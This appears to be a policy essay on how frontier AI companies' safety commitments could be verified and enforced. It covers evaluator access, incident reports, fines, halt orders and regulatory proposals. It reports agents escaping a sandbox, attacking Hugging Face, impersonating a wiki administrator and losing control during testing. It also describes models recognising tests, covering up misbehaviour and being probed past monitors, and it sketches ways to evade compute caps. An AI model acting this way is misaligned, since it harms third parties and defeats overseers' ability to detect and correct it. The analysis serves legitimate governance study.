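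In August, METR began a study of the pace of research at Anthropic, for which it had deeper access. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff held some 15 interviews and studied data on test scores, staffing, AI use and training. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the data, which includes the computing power Anthropic used for each kind of training. An inspector would need records like these to check a limit on capability research, and at least one company keeps them and has shown them to outsiders.

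METR still could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It told METR that it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers" (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). METR could say that evidence was missing and whether its conclusions depended on it.

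Anthropic counts information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive, so under these terms a company that exceeded a cap on a training run might be able to remove the figure that proved it from the published report. The evaluator could still publish the conclusion, but the company could dispute it without showing the evidence. Letting the evaluator give a regulator the unedited report would avoid this problem.

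Other developers have given outsiders access for shorter periods. One employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to get past OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents for misbehavior. METR reported on October 22 that they had found several new weaknesses.

### The gap between internal and public models

Outsiders see internal deployment least, and it may matter most for the pace of the race. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote in September that Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn’t generally available". It helped his team bring some plans forward by six months. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes him and cites OpenAI figures showing that, by mid-August, AI agents in the company's research organization were doing 3.1 days of work for every day a person worked.

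People who track only public models can miss what such use adds. Mowshowitz argues that the scores of Anthropic's released models fit steady progress apart from one jump, when Mythos arrived. That interpretation no longer fits once METR's chart includes unreleased models, and scores have clearly been rising faster. A regulator who relied on public releases might have concluded that Anthropic was progressing at its old pace when it was going almost twice as fast.

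A company's own statements may not give outsiders the missing information either. Anthropic wrote publicly in August that AI was making its research much faster, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the report.

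The public sentence left out how close the figure was, though it was not false. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A company that judges whether it has crossed its own thresholds can decide every close case in its own favor without lying.

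An inspector monitoring internal deployment would need to know when staff began using a model, what it could access and whether it was helping to build its successor. Companies can get this information from their usage logs. But they could also describe a model as experimental rather than deployed, even while it writes much of their code. A rule would work better if it counted a model as deployed once its output entered the company's software or research, whatever the company called the model.

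Amodei has proposed a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a new model may help to develop a more capable one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would go further and require the company to offer the model to the public for at least 90 days before using it this way. Everyone would then know when the period began, and many more people could look for faults in the model.

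Patel's rule is difficult to apply to models that may be too dangerous to release. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources. According to the summary of that report in *The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026), many employees of the two companies no longer believe that their most capable models can be sold safely, and some colleagues are debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only. Under Patel's rule, a company with such a model would have to give up using it for research or release it against its own employees' advice. Without the rule, the company could keep the model to itself, and outsiders would lose the little they now learn from public releases.

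### Incident reports and whistleblowers

Incident reports cover what inspectors did not foresee, but they can come late. In 2026 OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it to work together on their tasks. By May 26 they were making some edits under a name that imitated an administrator's. The public learned of this only in early September, although OpenAI seems to have known for months, according to Moody (2026), *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*. The delay was about eleven months for the earliest of the six incidents that OpenAI disclosed that month.

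A duty to report incidents can also reward companies for not looking for them. If the reporting deadline runs from the day a company discovers an incident, a company with poor monitoring has little to report and may appear safer than a careful rival. Incident reports also don't reveal most breaches of a limit, because a company can exceed a cap or shorten a test without causing an accident.

Whistleblowers can supply evidence that no log contains, such as why a manager shortened a test or that a "safety" project was really meant to make a model more capable. They may also notice a breach on the day it happens. Suppose 50 people know of a breach and each independently has a 2 percent chance of reporting it in a given quarter. The chance that at least one reports it that quarter is 64 percent, compared with 18 percent if only ten people know.

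A company can therefore lower its risk of exposure by telling fewer people. The risk also falls without any plan as AI agents do more of the research, because fewer employees see the work. Protecting employees who speak up from dismissal and lawsuits makes exposure more likely. If protection raised each person's chance of speaking from 2 to 5 percent, the chance that at least one of ten people would report would rise from 18 to 40 percent.

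Whistleblower protections have to cover reports that a company has broken a voluntary pledge. Breaking one is usually legal, so laws that protect people who report crimes may not help. Employees also need to be able to report to someone who can keep trade secrets and knows enough to judge the complaint. One person's account is rarely proof, but an auditor can use it to decide which logs to request.

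### One training run in three places

Suppose a rule limits every training run to 10²⁶ operations, and a company wants to use three times as many. It rents 50,000 chips from each of three cloud providers and trains a single model on all of them for 58 days. Each provider sees a run of 10²⁶ operations, exactly at the limit, but the three sites together pass the limit after 19 days.

If the providers report monthly and one authority adds up their figures, the first reports will show about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations. The company can reply that it is training three separate models. To refute this, the authority would have to see the training logs or the heavy traffic between sites working on the same model. An embedded evaluator with access to the logs could notice the breach within days.

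Alternatively, the company could move much of the work to inference. It could train a model with 10²⁶ operations, then use another 2 × 10²⁶ to have the model write and check solutions to practice problems. A short final round of training on the best solutions would make the model more capable. If the rule counts only training, the company would barely exceed the threshold, and it could stay under by making the first round slightly smaller.

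| Method | One run at three sites | Work moved to inference |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly reports from cloud providers | Suspicion after a month, if someone adds them up | A large total that could also come from serving customers |
| Attestation on today's chips | Notices nothing | Notices nothing |
| Proposed chips that detect training | Notice it only if they also identify the model | Correctly report inference, so raise no alarm |
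| Embedded evaluator | Days, from the training logs | Weeks, by comparing the text the model wrote with the text customers paid for |
| Yearly audit | Up to a year, if the logs survive | Up to a year, if the auditor thinks to ask |
| Incident report | Only if the model does harm | Only if the model does harm |
| Whistleblower | Any day, or never | Less likely, because staff may think it is allowed |

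A better definition of what the rule counts would help more than better chips. If the rule counted all the computing power used to make a model, including the power used to generate its training data, both schemes would plainly break it. The company's one remaining lawful way to gain capability would be to let the finished model think longer on each problem, and only a limit on internal deployment would cover that.

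### Money, secrets and models that notice tests

Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor. An auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient, and a company can look for one with a reputation for leniency. Anthropic says its evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR took no payment for the study of research at Anthropic, though it used free access to Anthropic's models. Other sources committed around $71 million to METR in the six months to August. AVERI accepts donations from employees of leading AI companies.

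An evaluator that takes no fee still needs the company's permission for access, and if it publishes something damaging, the company may not invite it back. A regulator that chose the evaluators and guaranteed their access would remove this dependence. Anthropic has promised a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support evaluators. Cotra suggests a check that needs no regulator, which is for evaluators to publish their evidence and methods. Other scientists could then tell which evaluators are competent, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones.

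Publishing evidence can expose a developer's trade secrets. Sharing those secrets with an evaluator also puts them at risk, because an organization that works with several developers is an attractive target for thieves. METR (2026) reported two security incidents that year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave them access to public models. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an opening METR had left by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses.

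Some researchers would give up most of the secrecy. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) discusses the AI Futures Project's plan for a deal between the United States and China. Every AI researcher could see almost anything that any other could see, and each side could object to work it found dangerous. Immediate sharing also ends the race in Gan's model, but the leading companies are unlikely to volunteer because they would lose their advantage.

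A narrower solution is for the evaluator to publish only whether a company has kept to its limit. This works fairly well for computing power, which can be measured against a numerical cap, but badly for the quality of safety tests, because readers cannot judge the evaluator's verdict without seeing the evidence for it.

The last difficulty is that some models can recognize when they are being tested and may then behave better than usual, so good results are a less reliable guide to how they will behave in ordinary use. A developer can also inflate results unintentionally if its training teaches a model to do well on particular tests. Evaluators can reduce the problem by studying records of the model's real work inside the company, but they need an embedded evaluator's access to do so. METR also warned in October that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehavior, and said that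 companies should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as their most critical security systems.

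## Do penalties outweigh the gain from breaking a rule?

Once an inspector has evidence of a breach, someone has to penalize the company. A company that cares only about money will follow a rule if the expected penalty for a breach, p × F, is greater than the gain from it, G, where p is the chance that the company pays the penalty and F is the penalty's size. The fines in American state laws are far too low to deter a leading developer. European fines are much larger, but they may come years after the breach.

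### What a three-week lead is worth

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The state can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For a company at the revenue threshold, the maximum first fine equals about 17 hours of revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the original fines were ten times as high.

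Suppose the company falsely reports that it has finished its safety tests and releases a model three weeks early. If the early release raises its revenue by 10 percent during those weeks, and half of the extra revenue is profit, the company gains about $1.4 million. The breach is therefore profitable even if the state is certain to fine it $1 million. A leading developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would gain about $58 million under the same assumptions, and would earn enough to cover the fine by releasing the model just nine hours early.

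The table shows how likely the maximum fine has to be before the breach stops paying.

| Maximum fine | Company with $500 million in revenue | Company with $20 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| New York, first violation ($1 million) | Always pays | Always pays |
| New York, later violation ($3 million) | 48% | Always pays |
| New York's original first fine ($10 million) | 14% | Always pays |
| European Union (€15 million or 3% of revenue, whichever is higher) | Under 10% | 10% |

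A 10 percent chance of a fine is harder to reach than it sounds, because someone has to notice the breach, and the authorities have to take up the case and win it. If the chances of these steps are 50, 50 and 70 percent, the company pays 17.5 percent of the time. The European fine would still deter the larger company, but not if any one of the three chances were halved, because the company would then pay only 8.75 percent of the time.

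These figures count only extra sales. In Gan's model, developers also compete for a prize, and when three developers are evenly matched, each one's expected share of the prize makes up half its value. If the larger company is worth $500 billion, a three-week lead would raise its chance of winning from 33.3 to 34.5 percent, a gain worth about $8.7 billion. Even if a European fine of $600 million were certain, it would cancel only 7 percent of that gain. Gan set the effect of a lead to match an assumed speed of racing, so the true gain could be much lower. But a fine that easily outweighs a few weeks of sales may do little to deter a company that thinks it is competing for the whole industry.

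### What the laws require

Three American states and the European Union have passed laws aimed at the developers of the most capable models.

| Law | Main duties of the largest developers | In effect | Enforcer | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; make no misleading statements | Since January 1, 2026 | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
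| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours; make no false statements | From January 1, 2027 | Attorney general and an office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report incidents; hire an independent auditor every year | Frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
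| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Document the model and have a copyright policy; for models that pose systemic risks, also assess and reduce those risks | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | European Commission, through its AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher |

The state laws apply to any developer whose models people in the state can use, which in effect means every major frontier developer in the world, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. A company that broke all three laws with one false statement could owe each state $1 million, but the $3 million total is still only about an hour and 20 minutes of revenue for the company with $20 billion a year.

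None of the three limits how fast a company may develop AI, and each lets the company write its own framework, so a vague framework constrains it no more than a vague pledge would. Under SB 53, a company can be fined for failing to follow its framework (Morrison Foerster, 2025), which turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but the company can also revise the framework.

Enforcement in each state depends largely on the attorney general. Customers and rivals cannot sue under the New York or Illinois laws, and only the attorney general can seek fines under California's SB 53, although that law lets employees sue if their company retaliates against them for reporting a danger (Wilson Sonsini compares the three laws). If an attorney general has other priorities, the chance of a penalty, p, falls to almost zero, however good the evidence is. Only Illinois requires a yearly audit, which should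 at least make breaches easier to find.

The AI Office has powers that no state regulator has. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model and order a company to reduce a risk (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). It can also restrict a model's sale or take the model off the market.

### The first alleged breach of SB 53

California's law had been in force for about five weeks when the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model meant to help it regain the lead in AI coding. It was the first model OpenAI rated a "high" cybersecurity risk under its safety framework. The framework called for special safeguards for such models against deception, sabotage of safety research and hidden capabilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without them.

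OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only for a model that could also act on its own for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure this ability, so it relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgment. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said he didn't find the wording ambiguous. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports both sides and adds that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

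The dispute shows how hard it is to enforce a promise that a company wrote for itself. To win, the state would have to prove what OpenAI's document meant. It might also have to prove that the model had an ability nobody knows how to measure. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought a violation would be embarrassing because the law requires so little. He summarized the requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

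### Investigations after the Hugging Face attack

The attack by OpenAI's agents in July did not even trigger SB 53's duty to report. That duty covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing, and to cases in which a model could break through another organization's security and expose confidential information. The legislative session was almost over by then, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

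California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on November 16 under the state's much older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI's internal culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, which would be close to corner-cutting. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and withheld details from investigators. OpenAI's spokesman said the suit singled out one company for a problem every major developer had found, and that OpenAI had been open about the attack and strengthened its safeguards.

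The older laws may be more dangerous for a company. California's unfair competition law sets fines of up to $2,500 per violation, but a court can count each misleading message as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson under this law and a related one. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices in question. Taking back profits alone is not enough of a deterrent, because a company that escapes punishment half the time can still expect to keep half of what it gains.

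In October, as part of its consumer protection inquiry, the Federal Trade Commission demanded records from OpenAI and Anthropic on safety incidents, privacy policies and the risks of autonomous AI, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* (2026). It then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an order, typically lasting 20 years, and then seek more than $50,000 each time the company violates it.

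An inquiry can hurt a company before the regulator issues any order. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the demand for testimony came on the day Anthropic was presenting its planned stock market listing, and that the company said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. If such news lowered the value of a $500 billion company by 1 percent, its owners would lose $5 billion, far more than any fine in the table above.

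In Europe, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. The requests went to more than 30 companies and mostly concerned safety and copyright, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). In October the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how their agents had escaped and whether any of the targets were in the EU. Pixel Magazine's *UE prepara processos contra OpenAI e Anthropic por fugas de agentes* (2026) reports that formal proceedings against both companies could begin in December or January, though a Commission spokesman said it was still assessing their answers.

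The Commission may find it hard to act quickly. Its unit for testing models started with 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and lawyers dispute how far the AI Act reaches (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). Under a separate law on online platforms, the Commission took two years from opening proceedings against the social network X to fining it in December 2025. At that pace, a fine for the escapes of summer 2026 would arrive around the beginning of 2029. In the forecasts that Gan used, the decisive part of the race lasts only 9 to 18 months, so the winner could pay the fine from what it gained by winning.

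### Liability and insurance

Lawsuits for damages have an advantage over fines because the payment grows with the harm. A company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. This incentive works only if the company can afford to pay for the harm. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion runs a 1 in 10,000 risk of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $500 million, but the developer can lose no more than it owns, so its own expected loss is $50 million. It would refuse to spend $100 million on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though the safeguard would prevent five times that much in expected damage.

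Legal scholars call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full judgment against it. Its shareholders can lose their shares but nothing more. Stricter liability rules don't help, since they only increase a debt it already couldn't pay. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed that courts award extra damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophic. The company would then pay for the larger risk while it still had the money.

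In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI over harm from ChatGPT, with claims that include negligence and strict liability, which means liability without proof of carelessness (PPC Land (2026)). The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable. No executive could pay for a catastrophe, but one who risks a personal fortune may be more careful than one who risks only the shareholders' money.

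Insurance can make a careless company pay before anything goes wrong. Suppose a developer buys $10 billion of cover and the insurer estimates a 1 percent chance each year of paying out all of it. The premium will be at least $100 million a year. If the insurer finds weak monitoring and doubles its estimate, the developer has to pay another $100 million a year until it fixes the problem. The insurer has a reason to look for such problems because it would have to pay the claim.

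But insurers need past accidents to estimate the chance of the next one, and AI has produced few large ones. Insurers also cap payouts. In this example, the cover would pay for only 0.2 percent of a $5 trillion disaster, so the premium would reflect almost none of the cost of the worst outcomes. And a judgment-proof company has little reason to buy more cover than the law requires, since it would be paying to protect other people.

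An insurance scheme for American nuclear power plants deals with part of this problem. If an accident at one plant costs more than its insurance covers, the operators of all plants have to contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. Each operator therefore has a financial reason to want the others to be careful. A similar pool for AI would make each developer bear some of the cost of a rival's carelessness, although $16 billion is also small compared with the cost of a catastrophe.

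### Customers, suppliers and staff

Businesses can switch to another developer's model within weeks because several models are nearly equal in quality. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue that lost 10 percent of its sales would lose about $38 million in revenue a week, without a trial. But customers mainly punish failures that affect them. A bank may drop a developer that leaks its data, but it has little reason to drop one whose agents broke into someone else's computers while the bank's own service kept running.

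Government customers can act even faster, but they may punish the wrong thing. When the Defense Department dropped Anthropic over the company's limits on military use, it penalized restraint and rewarded the rival that stepped in.

Cloud providers could stop a developer's work almost immediately by cutting off its rented chips, and a chip maker could refuse to sell the developer more. In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months, so a company that received no new chips for six months would end up with half as much computing power as its rivals. But a willing supplier would be hard to find, because the big cloud providers have their own stakes in the race. Competitors that jointly cut off a rival could also face an antitrust suit. A government can order suppliers to stop, but the threat is credible only if the government is willing to carry it out.

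Employees can quickly change a company's course. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The staff of a careless developer could use the same threat to demand more safety work. But many employees own shares that gain value when their company gets ahead, and in 2023 they defended a chief executive against the board whose job was to oversee him. When only the most safety-minded people leave, the company slows somewhat, but it also loses the people most likely to object the next time.

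### Orders to halt

The table gives rough estimates of how soon each sanction takes effect once a breach is known, and whether it removes the lead the company gained.

| Sanction | Time until it takes effect | Effect on the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Fine or damages | Usually years | Almost none |
| Higher insurance premium | Up to a year | Small |
| Loss of customers | Weeks to months | Less money for the next model |
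| Loss of rented computing power | Days | Large, if no other provider steps in |
| Loss of new chips | Months | Grows over time |
| Staff leaving | Days to months | Moderate, and larger if they join a rival |
| Order to halt | Days to weeks, if a regulator or court already has the power | Can remove it completely |

In a race, an order to halt deters developers better than a fine because they have plenty of money but little time. Suppose a company gains a lead of L weeks by breaking a rule, and a regulator makes it stop for H weeks with probability p. If losing a week hurts the company as much as gaining one helps it, breaking the rule leaves it worse off on average when p × H is greater than L. With a three-week lead and a 50 percent chance of being stopped, any halt longer than six weeks meets this condition.

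A regulator can set the length of a halt without knowing how much a week's lead is worth to the company, because a company that values the lead more also loses more by stopping. To set the right fine, the regulator would need to know which race the company thinks it is in, since a week's lead was worth about $19 million in the first example above and $2.9 billion in the second.

A halt on training and internal use would slow a company more than a halt on sales. European law allows the AI Office to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The company would then lose sales in Europe, but if its staff could still use the model to build the next one, it would keep much of its lead. Even under a halt on training and internal use, the company would keep what it had already learned, so the halt may need to last somewhat longer than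 the formula suggests.

When breaches are hard to detect, a halt must be very long to deter them. If the chance of being stopped is 10 percent, the halt would have to exceed 30 weeks, and a regulator that ordered it on weak evidence could ruin an honest company. Stopping the leader may also let a less careful rival take the lead. For these reasons a regulator may hesitate, and the company may persuade a judge to suspend the order while it appeals. If companies expect this, p, the chance of being stopped, falls and the threat deters them much less.

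The order also has to come before the developer has benefited from its lead. California asked a court to order changes 118 days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at about the time of that request.

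## Which institutions have been proposed to make commitments binding?

A regulator can stop a company in time only if it already has the power to do so when a breach is discovered. None of the American state laws described above gives a regulator that power. Proposals to fill the gap range from bodies run by developers to federal licenses. They differ in who sets the standard, who checks that companies meet it, who punishes those that don't, and what stops a company from leaving. If companies can leave freely, one will do so when the standard becomes expensive to meet, giving its rivals a reason to follow.

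### Industry bodies

The developers already have a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It lists working groups on biological, cyber and nuclear risks, on security and on safety frameworks, as well as a fund for safety research. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* explains that members agreed in March 2025 to warn each other about threats, worrying capabilities and weaknesses in their models. A company that hears of a new way around a rival's safeguards can then fix the same weakness in its own model.

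The agreement is voluntary, and the Forum has no inspectors and no power to fine anyone. It doesn't tell its members how long to test a model or when to hold one back. A member that left would lose little except the warnings.

The American nuclear power industry has a body that inspects its own members. Power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, and every company that runs a nuclear plant belongs to it. About every two years, INPO sends a team, including staff from other companies, to inspect and grade each plant. The political scientist Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how INPO's president showed every company's grades, by name, to a room full of chief executives. They all had reason to care about the worst plant, because another serious accident anywhere could have ended the whole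 industry.

A bad grade also costs money, because the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. The insurer also requires its customers to belong to INPO. A federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, backs up both INPO and the insurer and can close a plant. INPO needed that support at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant it had criticized for years with little effect. In March 1987 the commission closed the plant after learning that operators slept on duty. INPO then blamed the company's management in a harsh letter, and the two top executives left early the next year.

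American reactors had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns each in 1980 and fewer than two in 1990. INPO wasn't solely responsible for this drop, because federal regulation also became much stricter after Three Mile Island.

The chemical industry tried self-regulation without these supports. In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later, the American industry's trade association required its members to join a program called Responsible Care. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, accident prevention and emergency planning, but they reported on their own progress. In its first decade, the program did not require outside inspections, and the association expelled nobody for falling short.

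In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program. They compared toxic emissions from about 3,600 factories between 1987 and 1996, measuring each factory against similar ones in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more were more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly than non-members after the program began. A heavy polluter could benefit from the program's reputation without cutting its emissions, because the public couldn't tell which members had kept their promises.

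In two papers from 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger similarly estimated that membership raised a plant's toxic pollution by about 16 percent, but they also estimated that it cut accidents by about 69 percent. One explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbors. An AI industry body without sanctions might likewise prevent failures that embarrass developers but do little about harm to others.

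| | Who sets the standard | Who checks | Who punishes | What stops a company from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Each company | Each company | Nobody | Loss of the shared warnings |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Trade association | Each company | Nobody in practice | Loss of the association's other services |
| INPO | INPO, on top of federal rules | INPO and the federal regulator | Other executives, the insurer and the regulator | Loss of insurance |

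INPO's inspections, insurer and regulator probably explain much of the difference, but it also helped that most power companies in the 1980s were regional monopolies. They didn't compete for customers, so they lost little by showing each other how they ran their plants. AI developers do compete, and an OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic would see how a direct rival builds its products. AI developers would therefore need inspectors who don't work for a competitor. If their agreement also limited what developers release, it could break antitrust law.

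A law can stop companies from leaving a private body that supervises them. American stockbrokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes rules, inspects its members and can fine or expel them. An expelled firm can't carry on its business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises the authority. Congress could turn the Frontier Model Forum into a similar body, though the developers would have to give up most of their control over it.

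### Private regulators with a license

Gillian Hadfield, a co-author of the 2019 paper on cooperation, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefer competing private regulators. Under the plan in their *Regulatory Markets* (2023), a government sets a target, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators whose methods can achieve it. Every developer must hire one of these regulators and follow its rules, but can choose which. Regulators win clients by finding cheaper or less burdensome ways to meet the target, and lose their licenses if they fail to meet it.

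The danger is that developers will hire a lenient regulator. Suppose a strict regulator delays 25% of releases and a lenient one delays 5%, each time by three weeks. In the example above, three weeks were worth about $58 million to a developer with $20 billion in revenue. If that developer releases four models a year, it would gain about $46 million a year by hiring the lenient regulator.

The threat of losing its license keeps a regulator from being lenient only if the government can recognize leniency. The government could judge a regulator of self-driving cars by counting crashes, but AI catastrophes are too rare for that. If a lenient regulator let the yearly chance of a disaster rise from 0.1 to 1 percent, a disaster would still take 100 years on average. The government would instead have to look at smaller failures or repeat some of the regulator's tests.

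How the government pays private regulators also matters. Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han modeled this in *Both Eyes Open* (2023). They warn against paying regulators only when they catch unsafe behavior, because developers will adapt to how hard the regulators look, leaving regulators little to gain from looking harder. They recommend paying regulators unless the government finds that they missed something they should have caught.

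*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that suggests a simpler remedy. Factories there hired and paid their own pollution auditors, who reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true share was 59 percent. The experiment instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and sometimes double-checked their work. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants polluted less.

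Two of the three bills now before Congress rely on private inspectors, which they call independent verification organizations. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the first, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the bill as introduced, though Trahan has since revised it. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire a verifier. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time and would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if it found an imminent risk of catastrophe.

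Under that version, the verifier mainly judges whether a developer's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is loose enough that a developer that expects its model to cure cancer could justify a lot of risk, and the people at risk might not be the ones who benefit.

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the July bill's rules for keeping verifiers honest, which cover conflicts of interest, who funds a verifier and when a verifier must lose its license. Congress's auditors would also report every year on whether the verifiers were still independent of the industry. But the developer would still choose its verifier, and the Gujarat evidence suggests that it would help more to have the government assign them.

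Supporters of private verifiers think fixed rules would soon be out of date. The Foundation for American Innovation praises the bill for licensing experts instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues for private verifiers rather than paying the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to run the tests. It says the necessary tests don't exist yet, and the hope is that competing firms will invent them.

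That hope depends on a market with enough customers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs and suggests that, with so few, the government could assess them faster and more independently itself. Five customers can't support many competing verifiers, and a verifier with only one client depends heavily on keeping it.

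### Pauses that start with a failed test

The coordinated pausing scheme described above, which Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023, would slow developers down only after one developer's model fails a test. In its weakest version, only public pressure would hold companies to a pause, while in its strongest the law would require one.

Under the scheme, a bad test result does less harm to the company that finds it. A developer that pauses alone for eight weeks loses eight weeks to its rivals, but it can keep its place if they pause too. Whether it does depends on which work the rivals have to stop. Suppose the leader is three months ahead when its model fails a test. If only work on equally capable models has to stop, the runner-up can continue until it reaches the same level, which erases the lead after three months. The leader would then have reason to choose easy tests. If the runner-up has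 to stop at once, the leader keeps its lead, but a company with a harmless model has to pause because of a danger it didn't create.

More developers also mean more pauses. If each of ten developers failed a test once a year, and each failure paused all developers' work for four weeks, work could stop for 40 weeks a year. Companies would soon leave a voluntary scheme with so many pauses, or agree on tests that nobody fails. A legal requirement would stop them from leaving, but someone independent would still have to choose the tests and decide when work could resume.

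The tests also have to detect the danger. If they are too easy, as METR's were for Mythos 5, or if the model recognizes that it is being tested, the pause will start too late or never.

### Limits on speed

In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In his November essay, he set out five principles for a federal law: mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the frontier as a whole. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

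The speed limit targets recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model helps build a better one, which helps build the next one even faster. Companies would have to wait before using a much stronger model, perhaps for the 60 to 90 days mentioned earlier. Suppose a company would need 180 days to build its next model with the old one's help. The table shows how many days it would need if a new model sped up that work but the company had to wait before using it.

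| Speed of research with the new model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as fast | 120 | 125 | 140 | 150 |
| 3 times as fast | 60 | 69 | 100 | 120 |
| 10 times as fast | 18 | 31 | 72 | 99 |

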